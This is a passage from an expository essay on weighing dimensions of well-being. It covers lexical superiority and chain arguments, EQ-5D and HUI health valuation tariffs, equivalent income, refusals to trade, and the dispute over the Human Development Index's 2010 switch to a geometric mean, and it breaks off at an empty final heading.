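People can behave this way even if no number of good meals could make up for losing their health. Suppose that good health is worth 5, that a first comfort is worth 2, and that each further comfort adds half as much as the one before. The total value of the comforts, 2 + 1 + ½ + …, always stays below 4, so good health is strongly superior to comfort. Now suppose that each comfort carries a separate 10 percent risk of losing good health, and that the person keeps the comforts either way. The expected value is 5 with no comforts, 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5 with one, 7.05 with two, 7.15 with three and 7.03 with four. Someone who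 maximises expected value will therefore take the risk three times. They accept some risk to their health for the sake of comfort, but no number of comforts would persuade them to give up their health for certain.

### The chain of small steps

Chain arguments are a more serious threat to superiority. Suppose one life lasts 50 years at a quality of 100, and a second lasts twice as long at a quality of 99. Many people would say the second life is better, since the drop in quality is tiny and the gain in years is huge. A third life is twice as long again, at a quality of 98. After 99 steps, the quality is 1 and the life is unimaginably long. If each life is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, the last life is better than the first. Griffin and Parfit would deny this, so they have to deny either that every step is an improvement or that "better than" is transitive.

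Arrhenius and Rabinowicz consider a chain of goods in which the first is weakly superior to the last, meaning that some amount of the first is better than any amount of the last. They prove that if someone can rank all the options consistently, at least one good in the chain is weakly superior to the very next one. If the first good is not weakly superior to the second, then for any amount of the first, some amount of the second is at least as good. Some amount of the second must therefore also be better than any amount of the last, which makes the second good weakly superior to the last. The same reasoning applies to the rest of the chain, so if no earlier pair has the relation, the final pair must.

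Enough of one good can outrank any amount of a slightly worse good without a dramatic drop in value between them. This sounds odd, and the oddness seems a strong reason to reject superiority, but Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show how it can happen with a deliberately artificial example. In a chain of three goods, the first unit of each is worth 5, 3 and 2 respectively, and every further unit adds half as much as the unit before.

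| | One unit | Two units | Three units | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First good | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
| Second good | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6 |
| Third good | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

The first good is strongly superior to the third, because one unit of the first is worth 5 and no number of units of the third reaches 4. But the first is not strongly superior to the second, nor the second to the third, because three units of the second are better than one of the first, and three units of the third are better than one of the second. The first is only weakly superior to the second, and the second to the third. Two units of the first are worth 7.5, which no amount of the second can match, and two units of the second are worth 4.5, which no amount of the third can match.

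The example works only because it violates *independence*, the condition that replacing part of a whole with something at least as good always gives a whole that is at least as good. Two units of the third good are worth 3, the same as one unit of the second. But if someone has three units of the second good and replaces each with two units of the third, the total falls from 5.25 to about 3.94.

Anyone who accepts weak superiority without strong superiority has to give up independence. *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority* (Cato, 2026) proves this for a mild form of independence, after Karsten Klint Jensen had proved it for a stronger one. Suppose that ten excellent years are better than any number of drab years, but that six drab years are at least as good as one excellent year. If we replace the ten excellent years one at a time,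 each with six drab years, independence implies that no replacement makes the life worse. Sixty drab years are therefore at least as good as ten excellent ones, which contradicts the first assumption.

Cato also concludes that if independence holds and the first good in a chain is even weakly superior to the last, then a single unit of some good in the chain outranks any amount of the next. This is very hard to believe when neighbouring goods are almost the same. It is a particular problem for Griffin, who said that each added unit of the lesser good could keep the same value without the total ever reaching that of the greater good. Cato explains that Griffin mistakenly thought this could work when values simply add.

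For many goods, giving up independence is easy to accept, since it only requires that extra units of the same good add less and less. The builder can still add up scores across dimensions by transforming them first. Giving up independence is harder to accept for years of life, because a defender of Griffin would have to say that the millionth drab year adds less to a life than the first, though it feels no worse to live through.

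Arrhenius and Rabinowicz leave open whether one good can be superior to another, in the sense that enough of the first outranks any amount of the second. They find it hard to believe that this could be true of a pleasure and a slightly less intense one, so a hedonist may do better to reject superiority. On an objective list theory, they think it may not be a problem if a series of small losses leads to something strongly inferior.

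Chang's idea of parity offers another way to break the chain. If two neighbouring lives are on a par, the second isn't better than the first, so transitivity can't be used to show that the last life is better than the first. But this works only if the two lives stay on a par however much longer the second one becomes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that parity doesn't usually work like that. Chang agrees that if two careers are on a par, a large enough rise in salary can make one of them better. She suggests that chains like this one may be an exception, but that seems more like a way to avoid the conclusion than a reason to doubt it.

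### Goods that depend on the rest of a life

Holists reject an assumption that many of these arguments share, that a good's contribution doesn't depend on what surrounds it. In 1903, G. E. Moore held that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, and called such wholes *organic unities*. He thought that awareness of a beautiful object could have great value even if the object alone and awareness alone had little. Moore wrote the value of a whole as the sum of its parts' values plus an extra amount for the whole as such. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz note that this extra amount may just be the difference between the whole's value and that sum. If so, the formula fits any judgement and can't help rank lives without some account of which combinations are valuable.

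In Thomas Hurka's account of balanced lives, the value of a little more of one good compared with a little more of another depends on how much of each the person already has. Someone with great knowledge and few achievements gains more from another achievement than from more knowledge.

Critics object that this ideal would turn people into mediocre dabblers. Hurka replies that the best achievable lives will usually involve moderate specialisation, because trying for balance has practical drawbacks as well as benefits. Suppose a person who divides their time evenly between two goods scores 50 on each, a person who favours one scores 80 and 40, and a person who pursues only one scores 95 and 5. The geometric means are 50, 56.6 and 21.8, so the moderate specialist comes first even under a rule that rewards balance.

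Hurka's kind of holism is mild enough for a sum of logarithms to represent it. A stronger kind, in which the trade-off between two goods depends on a third, violates mutual preferential independence, so no sum over the original dimensions can represent it. Chang goes further and argues that a life with more pleasure, but otherwise the same, may be no better, because too much pleasure can unbalance it. If she is right, Pareto dominance isn't always a safe guide. A defender could reply that balance is itself a dimension, so the life with more pleasure is worse in one respect and doesn't dominate.

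In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hooker defends the opposite view, that the elements are separable. He lists pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. To test whether something belongs on the list, he imagines two lives that are as alike as possible except that one contains more of it. He counts it as an element if that life is better for the person living it and no difference in the other goods explains why. He uses this method to argue that even pleasure from a trivial source is good for a person.

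Hooker's test is good evidence that each item on his list matters in the lives he imagines, but weaker evidence about how much each one matters in other lives. A new friendship could improve both a lonely life and a life full of friends, but by different amounts. A holist like Hurka, who thinks that how much a good adds to a life varies with context, can therefore accept Hooker's whole list.

### When every option is wrong

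Even a correct ranking of the options can leave out something important. In *The Costs of Tragedy*, Nussbaum (2000) distinguishes the "obvious question" of what to do from the "tragic question" of whether any available option is free from serious moral wrongdoing. She argues that cost-benefit analysis helps with the obvious question but not the tragic one, and that people who rely on it often fail to notice that their situation is tragic.

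Suppose a poor family can't buy enough food unless their daughter leaves school to work. Sending her to work may be the best option they have, and a good scalarisation would rank it first. But if every child is entitled to an education, she has still suffered a wrong, and a higher total doesn't cancel it. Nussbaum thinks recognising this is useful because it leads people to ask how to design a society where such choices are rarer. Free school meals, for example, might let the girl both eat and study.

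On Griffin's explanation, such choices feel tragic because the chosen good doesn't replace the one given up, even when it is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of someone who chooses two scoops of vanilla ice cream over one of chocolate. They may clearly prefer the vanilla and still miss the chocolate. A sense of loss is therefore no evidence that the options were incomparable.

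Griffin's point is correct, but Nussbaum's argument depends on the claim that people are entitled to a threshold level of each central capability, not on a sense of loss. Someone who accepts that claim can still rank every option, but they also need to record whether the best one leaves anybody without something they are owed. This is because two policies can have the same total when only one of them keeps a child out of school.

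## How people trade one dimension against another

For decades, survey researchers have asked people how much of one good in their lives they would give up for more of another, though philosophers disagree about whether such exchange rates exist. These methods are most developed in health, because health services have to compare treatments that relieve pain with treatments that help people walk or live longer.

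### Trading years of life for better health

The standard method is the *time trade-off*. An interviewer describes a health state and asks the respondent to compare living in it for ten years and then dying with living a shorter life in full health. The interviewer varies the length of the shorter life until the respondent finds the two equally good. If that happens at seven years, the state has a value of 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7, on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0.

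The calculation assumes that every year matters equally to the respondent. Someone who cares little about the distant future will readily give up the last few years, so a low value may partly reflect impatience.

Some respondents would rather die at once than spend ten years in a very bad state. For these respondents, the newer composite time trade-off puts ten healthy years before the ten bad ones. If a respondent finds this twenty-year life as good as six healthy years, the bad state has a value of (6 − 10) ÷ 10 = −0.4.

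Health economists multiply these values by time to get *quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs. Two years at 0.7 make 1.4 QALYs. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) compares the extra cost of a new treatment with the extra QALYs it brings.

NICE describes health with a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original version has three levels for each dimension (no problems, some problems and extreme problems), which makes 243 possible states. That is too many to ask about, so researchers ask respondents to value a sample of states and fit a formula that predicts the rest. That formula gives the exchange rates between the dimensions.

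### One health state, two formulas

The first British formula, or *tariff*, came from a 1993 survey. *Reporting uncertainty as standard errors around point estimates of values* (Devlin, Abangma and colleagues, 2023) re-estimates it from the 2,995 of the original 3,395 interviews that met the quality criteria. The results differ only slightly from the published ones. The tariff starts at 1 and subtracts the following amounts.

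| Dimension | Some problems | Extreme problems |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 0.069 | 0.313 |
| Self-care | 0.104 | 0.213 |
| Usual activities | 0.036 | 0.094 |
| Pain or discomfort | 0.123 | 0.385 |
| Anxiety or depression | 0.071 | 0.237 |

It also subtracts 0.081 if the person has any problem at all, and a further 0.269 if any dimension is at its worst level. Health economists call this last amount the *N3 term*. The tariff subtracts it only once, however many dimensions are at their worst. A person with some problems walking, extreme pain and no other problems therefore scores

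1 − 0.081 − 0.069 − 0.385 − 0.269 = 0.196.

The Health Utilities Index Mark 3, a Canadian measure, multiplies instead. It covers eight dimensions: vision, hearing, speech, walking, use of the hands, emotion, cognition and pain. David Feeny and colleagues published its formula in 2002:

u = 1.371 × (b₁ × b₂ × … × b₈) − 0.371.

Each *b* is 1 if the person has no problem in that dimension and lower if they do. Walking with difficulty, but without equipment or help, has a *b* of 0.93, and severe pain that prevents most activities has a *b* of 0.55. The same person therefore scores 1.371 × 0.93 × 0.55 − 0.371 = 0.330.

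The gap between 0.196 and 0.330 arises partly because the two measures word their levels differently and used different surveys, so it is more informative to compare how each formula treats a second problem. Under the Canadian formula, the walking difficulty lowers the score by 0.096 in someone who is otherwise healthy but by only 0.053 in someone who already has severe pain. Under the British tariff, it lowers the score by 0.069 in anyone who already has another problem.

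The N3 term, which subtracts 0.269 when any dimension is at its worst level, has a stranger effect. In the values that Devlin and colleagues list, reducing extreme pain to moderate pain adds 0.532 for someone with no other problems but only 0.263 for someone who also has extreme mobility problems, because the 0.269 is still subtracted for that person. A health service that follows the tariff will therefore get about twice as much credit for treating the pain of the person who is otherwise well.

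The 0.269 penalty for having any extreme problem can reverse a ranking. Suppose Eve has extreme problems with usual activities, and Frank has some problems with mobility, self-care and pain. If neither is anxious or depressed, Eve scores 0.556 and Frank 0.623. If both become extremely anxious, Eve scores 0.320 and Frank 0.118, because the penalty now applies to Frank and already applied to Eve. Their ranking depends on a level of anxiety that they share, so the tariff violates mutual preferential independence, and no sum over the five dimensions can reproduce its rankings. The Canadian formula and the geometric mean both satisfy this condition.

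### The newest British values

The current version of the questionnaire has five levels for each of its five dimensions, and therefore describes 3,125 states. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) reports values from 1,200 interviews, in which a representative sample of UK adults valued 102 of those states using the composite time trade-off. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) states that, from 27 August 2026, NICE's standard analyses for adults use the new values.

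The new UK values appear to have no N3 term, a penalty that belongs to no single dimension. ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026), an announcement by the professional society for health economics, describes the scoring as a deduction for each level of each dimension. Cheng and colleagues also break down the differences between the new values and an earlier set for England by dimension, which would leave a remainder if one set had such a penalty.

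The new UK EQ-5D-5L value set gives more relative weight to anxiety or depression and usual activities, and less to mobility and self-care, according to OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*. The value of the worst state has barely changed, from −0.594 to −0.567, but the states between it and full health score higher on average, which changes which treatments look worth buying. In *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026) recalculated 39 past NICE decisions with the new values. The QALYs gained from cancer treatments rose by 12.5 percent on average. For non-cancer treatments that improved quality of life without extending life, the QALYs gained fell by 37.5 percent and the cost per QALY rose by 61.4 percent.

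To see why, suppose the old values put a patient's state at 0.5 and the new ones put it at 0.6. A drug that adds a year of life in that state now gains 0.6 QALYs, up from 0.5. A drug that improves the patient's state to 0.8 for a year, as valued by both sets, now gains 0.2, down from 0.3. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) lists migraine, psoriasis and ulcerative colitis among the conditions whose treatments came out worse under the new values, and accepts that the change could harm some people with chronic and disabling conditions.

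OHE, a health economics research organisation, warns that the new questionnaire and interview method may explain some of the difference since 1993, so it may not all reflect a change in the British public's preferences. For the earlier England values, *Valuing health-related quality of life (2018)* combined time trade-offs with simpler choices between states, using answers from 996 people. Its lowest value is −0.285, about half as far below zero as the new UK figure. When Cheng and colleagues scored the same questionnaires with both sets of values, people who rated their own health as very bad averaged 0.313 with the England values and 0.243 with the UK values. NICE had declined to use the England values because reviewers criticised the data and the modelling, so the two studies aren't equally trusted. Still, the exchange rates for severe illness clearly depend on how a study is done as well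 as on what respondents prefer.

The trade-offs people make also depend on whose life the question is about. The time trade-off asks people about their own health. OHE reports that when surveys ask how a health service should treat people near the end of life, many respondents favour improving quality of life over extending it. The new values tend to move NICE towards favouring longer life instead.

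### Asking about a whole life

Health economists can use years of life as a common unit. Surveys of overall well-being have to compare things like friendship, freedom and income, and many just ask people how important each one is.

Decancq, Van Ootegem and Verhofstadt (2011), in *What if we voted on the weights of a multidimensional well-being index?*, used a survey in which 1,552 people in Flanders rated the importance of nine dimensions from 1 to 10. Health had the highest median rating, at 9, and education the lowest, at 6. Opinions on education varied widely, with a tenth of respondents rating it 2 or lower and a tenth rating it 9 or higher. The researchers then simulated a vote in which a set of weights won support by ranking pairs of dimensions as respondents did. Equal weights came last. The test puts equal weights at a disadvantage because they never rank one dimension above another,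 but the result still undermines the idea that people would choose them.

Decancq and colleagues got very different weights from the same survey when they based them on life satisfaction. Health, which respondents called the most important dimension, received 7 percent of the total weight in one version and none in another, while personal relationships received over 20 percent in both.

Importance ratings don't show how much of one dimension people would give up for more of another. Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Nichole Szembrot studied these trade-offs more directly in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014). They compiled a list of 136 aspects of well-being and asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of options that offered more of some aspects and less of others. From these choices they estimated the relative value of a small improvement in each aspect.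 The estimates were high for aspects related to family, health, security, values and freedom, as well as for happiness and life satisfaction. Happiness was therefore one of several things people valued, which is a problem for using it as the only measure.

*Composite indices and preference-based measures of wellbeing*, a policy brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), explains how such choices could become a personal index. Respondents rate their level of each aspect from 0 to 100, and the index adds up these ratings using weights derived from their choices. The main difficulty is that people use rating scales differently. Two people at the same level may rate it 70 and 50, and the same person may use the scale differently a few years later. Benjamin and colleagues have proposed calibration questions to correct for this, but researchers are still testing how well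 they work.

### Equivalent income

Economists who want to avoid rating scales for well-being often use *equivalent income*. They choose a reference level for every dimension except income, such as perfect health, and find the income at which a person would consider life at those levels exactly as good as their present life.

The JRC brief gives an example with two people. A earns €50,000 and has a health score of 70 out of 100, while B earns €40,000 and has a score of 100. If A would give up €1,000 for each extra point of health, A's equivalent income is

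50,000 − 1,000 × (100 − 70) = €20,000.

B is already in perfect health and so has an equivalent income of €40,000. B therefore counts as better off, although A earns more.

The method also allows people to have different exchange rates. If A would give up only €200 a point, A's equivalent income is €44,000 and A counts as better off than B. The rate comes from A's own preferences, so no expert has to decide how much health matters to A. However, respecting differing preferences can conflict with Pareto dominance.

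A second difficulty is that the reference level can determine who counts as worse off. Suppose A's rate is €200 a point and B's is €1,000, and the economist takes a health score of 70 as the reference instead of 100. A is already at 70, so A's equivalent income is €50,000. B would need an extra €30,000 to accept a fall in health from 100 to 70, so B's equivalent income is €70,000. B is now ahead, although neither person's life or preferences have changed. JRC replies that choosing a reference lets policy makers express different ethical principles, and that ordinary indices require a similar choice of bounds for each dimension. Both points are fair, but they mean that the ranking doesn't depend on preferences alone.

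Recent European studies show that the method can change the assessment of a whole economy. According to JRC, Boarini and colleagues (2022) found that economic output across 28 rich countries grew slightly between 2008 and 2013, while their measure of well-being, which accounted for unemployment and life expectancy, fell substantially. Decancq and Gamage (2023) included income, employment, crime, pollution and health. They found that inequality of well-being in the European Union rose between 2008 and 2015, and that health was a main cause. They inferred people's exchange rates separately for each country from life satisfaction data. If life satisfaction understates the importance of health, as the Flemish figures suggest it might, their results have the same problem.

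Decancq has since proposed asking people directly. His respondents compare their own lives with hypothetical lives that are equally good in income, health and education, and their choices show which of these lives they consider as good as their own. The JRC notes that no European survey yet regularly collects such preferences.

### People who refuse to trade

All of these methods assume that respondents will trade one dimension against another, but some refuse. In a time trade-off, a person may be unwilling to give up any of the ten years of life, however bad the health state is. In a choice experiment, a person may always pick the option with better health, whatever the other option offers. Such refusals look like lexical priority, but there are at least three less dramatic explanations.

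People who always choose health over money in a survey may do so because it doesn't offer them enough money. If each choice sets 20 points of health against at most €10,000, anyone who values health at more than €500 a point will choose health every time. Researchers then can't tell whether that person would accept €600 a point or refuse any amount. The time trade-off method has a similar limit. Its composite version usually moves in steps of six months, so a respondent who would give up only three months of life for perfect health may appear unwilling to give up any. The health state then gets a value of 1, the same as full health.

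The respondent may also be using an easy rule, "pick the healthier one", because comparing five or six attributes at once is tiring. If so, the researcher learns little about how they would decide if the choice were real.

A third possibility is protest. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studies *taboo trade-offs*, which set something people regard as sacred against money or another ordinary good. In an experiment he and colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who could either pay for a five-year-old boy's liver transplant or spend the million dollars on other hospital needs. Even when the administrator saved the boy, participants thought less of him if he had deliberated for a long time than if he had decided quickly. When he had to choose between two boys who each needed a transplant, which Tetlock calls a *tragic* trade-off, participants thought better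 of him if he had deliberated for a long time.

People can therefore object to someone even considering a trade. A respondent who won't say what a friendship is worth in euros may not want to be the sort of person who would put a price on one, much as the spouse in Raz's example would refuse money for a month apart. However, Tetlock's experiment concerned another person's life, and people may feel freer to make trades within their own lives. It can also help to word the question without money. JRC mentions a version of equivalent income that uses years of life instead, which avoids putting a price on health.

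Researchers can test whether a refusal to trade reflects a strict priority by raising the offer, or by making the loss very small or very unlikely. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner did this in 2000 with values that people said they would never trade. Many participants accepted a trade when the harm was small or unlikely enough, or withdrew their claim after thinking of counterexamples. People make similar trades in daily life, such as accepting a small risk of a fatal crash to drive across town for a good meal. It seems likely that most refusals in surveys are overstatements, and that a formula with strict priority would misrepresent the people who made them.

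Dropping everyone who won't trade health leaves a sample that cares less about health than the public does. A better practice is to ask respondents whether they would reconsider their answers. In the new UK health survey, participants could mark values they would reconsider, and Rowen and colleagues excluded those values. If people still refuse after reviewing their answers and being offered a better trade, their refusals should stay in the results.

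### When hardship changes what people want

Even honest and careful answers may be a poor guide to well-being. Amartya Sen argued that people deprived for a long time often learn to want only what seems possible. A woman who never had the chance to go to school may say that education matters little to her. If an index used her stated trade-offs between education and other dimensions, it would count her lack of schooling as only a small loss.

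Equivalent income avoids one form of this problem. Suppose two people each have €30,000 and a health score of 60 out of 100, and each would give up €500 for a point of health. One has become used to being ill and reports high life satisfaction, while the other is miserable. Both have an equivalent income of €10,000, so the first person's illness still counts in full despite the high life satisfaction. But if years of illness have also reduced the amount the first person would give up to €100 a point, that person's equivalent income rises to €26,000, and the method no longer protects against adaptation.

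Adaptation is not always a mistake. Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) asked 49 kidney patients on dialysis and 49 healthy people about their mood at random moments for a week. The patients were about as happy as the healthy people, but the healthy people expected life on dialysis to be much worse. If patients value a health state at 0.8 and the public values it at 0.6 partly because it fails to foresee adaptation, part of the gap is due to the public's error.

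One drawback of using the patients' value is that people who cope well with an illness would have a weaker claim to treatment, because a cure would gain them only 0.2 QALYs a year instead of 0.4. Patients who feel fine may still want very much to be able to travel, work full time or live longer, which a measure of mood does not capture.

People may also lack settled preferences to report. JRC describes evidence that respondents often construct their preferences during the survey and that details such as the order of the questions influence them. This is less of a problem for familiar choices, such as whether to work longer hours for more pay, than for choices between hypothetical lives with unfamiliar illnesses.

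People's exchange rates between dimensions deserve the most weight when they know both dimensions from experience, and the least when they have only imagined one of them or never had a real chance at it. Mill's test for higher pleasures relied on people who knew both pleasures well. Health researchers can similarly interview people who have recovered from an illness, but no interview can show how a woman who never went to school would choose if she had been educated.

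## Averages that penalise imbalance, and the Human Development Index

Someone with no friends might give up more health for a new friendship than someone with ten. An index builder can allow for this with a power mean, which Mazziotta and Pareto (2020), in *Composite Indices Construction*, write as

M = (w₁x₁^r + w₂x₂^r + … + wₘxₘ^r)^(1/r),

where x₁, …, xₘ are the scores, the weights w₁, …, wₘ add up to one, and *r* is the adjustable exponent.

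With an exponent of 1, this is the ordinary mean. Lowering the exponent lowers the total for any life with uneven scores but doesn't change it for a life with the same score in every dimension. The formula is undefined at an exponent of 0, because 1/r would divide by zero, but the result approaches the geometric mean as the exponent approaches 0.

As the exponent falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score. At an exponent of −10, for example, a score of 20 adds about 3.4 million times as much to the sum inside the brackets as a score of 90 does, so the lowest score almost entirely determines the result. Exponents above 1 raise the result above the ordinary mean. Mazziotta and Pareto use them only for indices in which a higher number is worse, such as an index of poverty.

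### How the exponent sets the exchange rate

With equal weights, the value of one unit of dimension 1, in units of dimension 2, is

(x₂ ÷ x₁)^(1 − r).

Economists usually describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is 1 ÷ (1 − r) for a power mean. It is the percentage change in the ratio x₂ ÷ x₁ that accompanies a 1 percent change in the exchange rate, among options that are equally good overall. If the elasticity is high, a person can trade a lot of one dimension for another before the exchange rate changes much.

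The table applies five exponents to the three futures described earlier. Their scores on health, relationships and material security are (90, 20, 90) for A, (60, 60, 60) for B and (80, 45, 70) for C. The third column shows how many points of health make up for each point of relationships lost in future A, when the loss is small.

| Exponent | Elasticity | Health per point of relationships, in A | A | B | C |
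|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary mean) | Unlimited | 1 | **66.7** | 60 | 65 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 1 | 4.5 | 54.5 | 60 | **63.2** |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0.5 | 20.25 | 41.5 | 60 | **61.2** |
| −2 | 0.33 | 91.1 | 33.0 | **60** | 59.3 |
| Towards −∞ (lowest score) | 0 | No amount is enough | 20 | **60** | 45 |

Option C ranks first for every exponent between about 0.8 and −1.6, so someone who prefers C doesn't have to choose the exponent precisely. The exchange rates are more sensitive to the exponent. Each time it drops by 1, the rate in option A is multiplied by 4.5, and at −2 a point of relationships is worth more health than most people could gain. As with weights, it seems better to ask people which of these rates they would accept than to ask how much they dislike imbalance.

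The geometric mean, which the Human Development Index and some AI benchmarks use, has the same exchange rate as a sum of logarithms. With three equally weighted scores, a small rise in x₁ increases the geometric mean G by G ÷ (3x₁) per unit. Dividing this by the same expression for x₂ gives an exchange rate of x₂ ÷ x₁, so a 1 percent rise in any score makes up for a fall of about 1 percent in any other.

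The geometric mean produces extreme trade-off rates when one score is near zero. Scores of 60, 60 and 1 have a geometric mean of 15.3. Raising the lowest score from 1 to 2 increases the mean by 4.0, but raising one of the others from 60 to 61 increases it by less than 0.1. To match the gain from that one point, one of the higher scores would have to double to 120, which is impossible on a scale that stops at 100.

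### A new formula in 2010

The Human Development Index (HDI) is the best-known index that penalises imbalance. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published it since 1990, and it ranks countries by life expectancy, education and national income per person. UNDP takes the logarithm of income, so that an extra dollar counts for less in a rich country than in a poor one, and then rescales each indicator between fixed bounds.

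Until 2010 the HDI was the ordinary mean of the three scores, and since then it has been the geometric mean. The 2010 report said the new method "captures how well rounded a country's performance is across the three dimensions" (quoted in Anand 2018, *Recasting Human Development Measures*). Rodríguez, then head of research at the office that produces the reports, defended the change in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010). He wrote that under the old formula, how much a dimension counted did not depend on how much of it a country already had. The economist Meghnad Desai had made a similar complaint in 1991.

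Another argument concerns incentives. Pinar (2018), in *Multidimensional Well-Being and Inequality Across the European Regions*, points out that under an ordinary mean, a government can raise its total by improving the easiest dimensions and neglecting the rest. The geometric mean gives it more reason to improve its weakest dimension, unless progress there is much more expensive.

### The price of a year of life

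Martin Ravallion, then director of research at the World Bank, examined how the new formula traded off income against life expectancy. He reports in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* that one extra year of life expectancy was worth $0.51 of annual income per person in Zimbabwe and $8,800 in Qatar. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's average annual income by 52 cents and cut life expectancy by a year would therefore have increased its HDI.

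These figures follow from the exchange rate of the geometric mean. Once we convert the scores back into years and dollars, the value of a year of life is

Y × (ln Y − ln Y_min) ÷ (L − L_min),

where Y is income per person, L is life expectancy, and Y_min and L_min are the lower bounds. Zimbabwe had an income of $176 and a life expectancy of about 47 years, and the lower bounds were $163 and 20 years. This gives about $0.50, which matches Ravallion's figure apart from rounding.

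Under an ordinary mean with the same bounds, a year of life would have been worth 10.3 percent of income in every country, or about $18 in Zimbabwe. The geometric mean multiplies that amount by the income score divided by the health score. Zimbabwe's income score was about 0.01 and its health score about 0.43, so the value fell to less than 0.3 percent of income. This happened because income was Zimbabwe's lowest score, and the geometric mean gives more weight to gains in lower scores. The effect was weaker elsewhere, but Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, found that the switch to the geometric mean lowered the value of a year of life in all but eight of the 169 countries.

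Part of the gap between Zimbabwe and Qatar arises because the HDI uses the logarithm of income, which makes a year of life worth more dollars in richer countries even without the geometric mean. Ravallion notes that average income was 460 times higher in the richest country than in the poorest, while a year of life was worth over 17,000 times more. The logarithm accounts for the factor of 460, and the geometric mean for a further factor of nearly 40.

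The low value of longevity also made it almost impossible for Zimbabwe to improve its ranking through better health. It had the lowest HDI, at 0.14, followed by the Democratic Republic of Congo at 0.24. Anand cites Ravallion's calculation that Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to catch up through health alone. By contrast, Ravallion (2010) found in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* that the new formula valued an extra year of schooling at many times what it adds to earnings.

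### The defence

Rodríguez replied that the HDI measures capabilities, and that reading its exchange rates as the "value" of a life is a mistake. He argued that the large differences in these rates between countries show only that extra income does little for people's capabilities in rich countries. He added that the new formula had barely changed the overall picture. Sub-Saharan Africa's HDI was 62.3 percent of the world figure, and would have been 64.1 percent under the old formula.

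Ravallion had a good answer to the first point. If exchange rates don't matter, it is hard to see why the old formula's constant rates needed fixing. He also showed that the lower value of income in rich countries isn't the whole explanation, because longevity now counts for less in poor ones. In Zimbabwe, an extra year of life added less than 0.002 to the HDI under the geometric mean, compared with about 0.005 under an ordinary mean with the new bounds. Rodríguez's figures for Africa are fair evidence that the new formula didn't transform the region's standing, but a regional average reveals little about the countries with the most uneven scores, which were Ravallion's concern.

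Klugman, Rodríguez and Choi (2011), in *The HDI 2010*, continued the defence. Pinar cites them for the argument that the geometric mean is a middle ground, because it allows some compensation between dimensions but not unlimited compensation at a constant rate. This is a good reason to choose an exponent below 1, but it doesn't explain why the exponent should be 0, since 0.5 is also a middle ground.

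### A different index and a paradox

Ravallion agreed that constant rates were a defect and proposed an index by the economist Satya Chakravarty as a better remedy. Chakravarty transforms each score so that further gains count for less, then takes the ordinary mean. With a square root as the transformation, a year of life in Zimbabwe would have been worth about $3, which is six times the figure under the geometric mean but far below $18.

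The two indices are more similar than the dispute suggests. The version of Chakravarty's index that averages the square roots of the scores ranks countries exactly as a power mean with an exponent of 0.5 does, and the HDI is a power mean with an exponent of 0. For rankings and exchange rates between dimensions, the two therefore differ only in their exponent.

Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, compared the two approaches and found that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible exchange rates but the HDI produces more sensible rankings. In an invented example of this conflict, one country scores 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10, and another scores 0.50 on all three dimensions. The geometric mean ranks the balanced country first, by 0.50 to 0.45, while the sum of square roots ranks the uneven one first, by 2.27 to 2.12. Many people would want the balanced country to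 rank first, but they may object to the exchange rate that the geometric mean implies in the uneven country. There, one point of the weakest dimension is worth 9.5 points of either of the others, compared with about 3 under the sum of square roots.

Zambrano proposes identifying which assumptions behind each index cause the odd results, dropping them, and asking the public what the exchange rates should be. The survey methods used for health could supply such answers, but their difficulties would apply here too.

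### The case for going back

Anand wants UNDP to return to the ordinary mean. One of UNDP's aims in using the geometric mean was to stop changes in any dimension from going unnoticed, but he points out that it can fail to do this. A country that scores 0.5 on health, 0.4 on education and 0 on income has a geometric mean of 0. If its health score rises to 0.8, the geometric mean is still 0, while the ordinary mean rises from 0.3 to 0.4.

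Statisticians sometimes avoid this problem by replacing zeros with small positive numbers. In its Gender Inequality Index, which also uses geometric means, UNDP treated countries with no women in parliament as if women held 0.1 percent of the seats. Anand asks why it didn't use 0.01 or 0.001 percent. In a geometric mean of three equally weighted scores, making the replacement 100 times smaller cuts the result to less than a quarter of its value.

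Anand's main objection is ethical. An extra year of life added the same amount to the HDI in every country under the old formula, but under the new one it adds less where income and schooling are lower, which he thinks goes against the principles of human development.

This objection applies when people compare the size of changes in the HDI, but not when they use it to rank countries. The logarithm of the HDI ranks countries in the same order as the HDI itself, and an extra year of life adds the same amount to that logarithm in any two countries with equal life expectancy, however poor one of them is. People often do compare the size of changes. Jagran Josh's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), for example, reports that India's HDI has risen by 60.6 percent since 1990.

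The old formula also treated countries less equally than Anand's argument suggests. A year of life added a fixed number of index points in every country, but a 1 percent rise in income also added a fixed number. In dollars, a year of life was therefore still worth hundreds of times more in the richest country than in the poorest. The choice of bounds would also still matter with the ordinary mean. Anand suggests bounds of 40 and 90 years for life expectancy, which, with the 2010 bounds for income, would raise the value of a year of life from 10.3 to 13 percent of income.

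### The formula today

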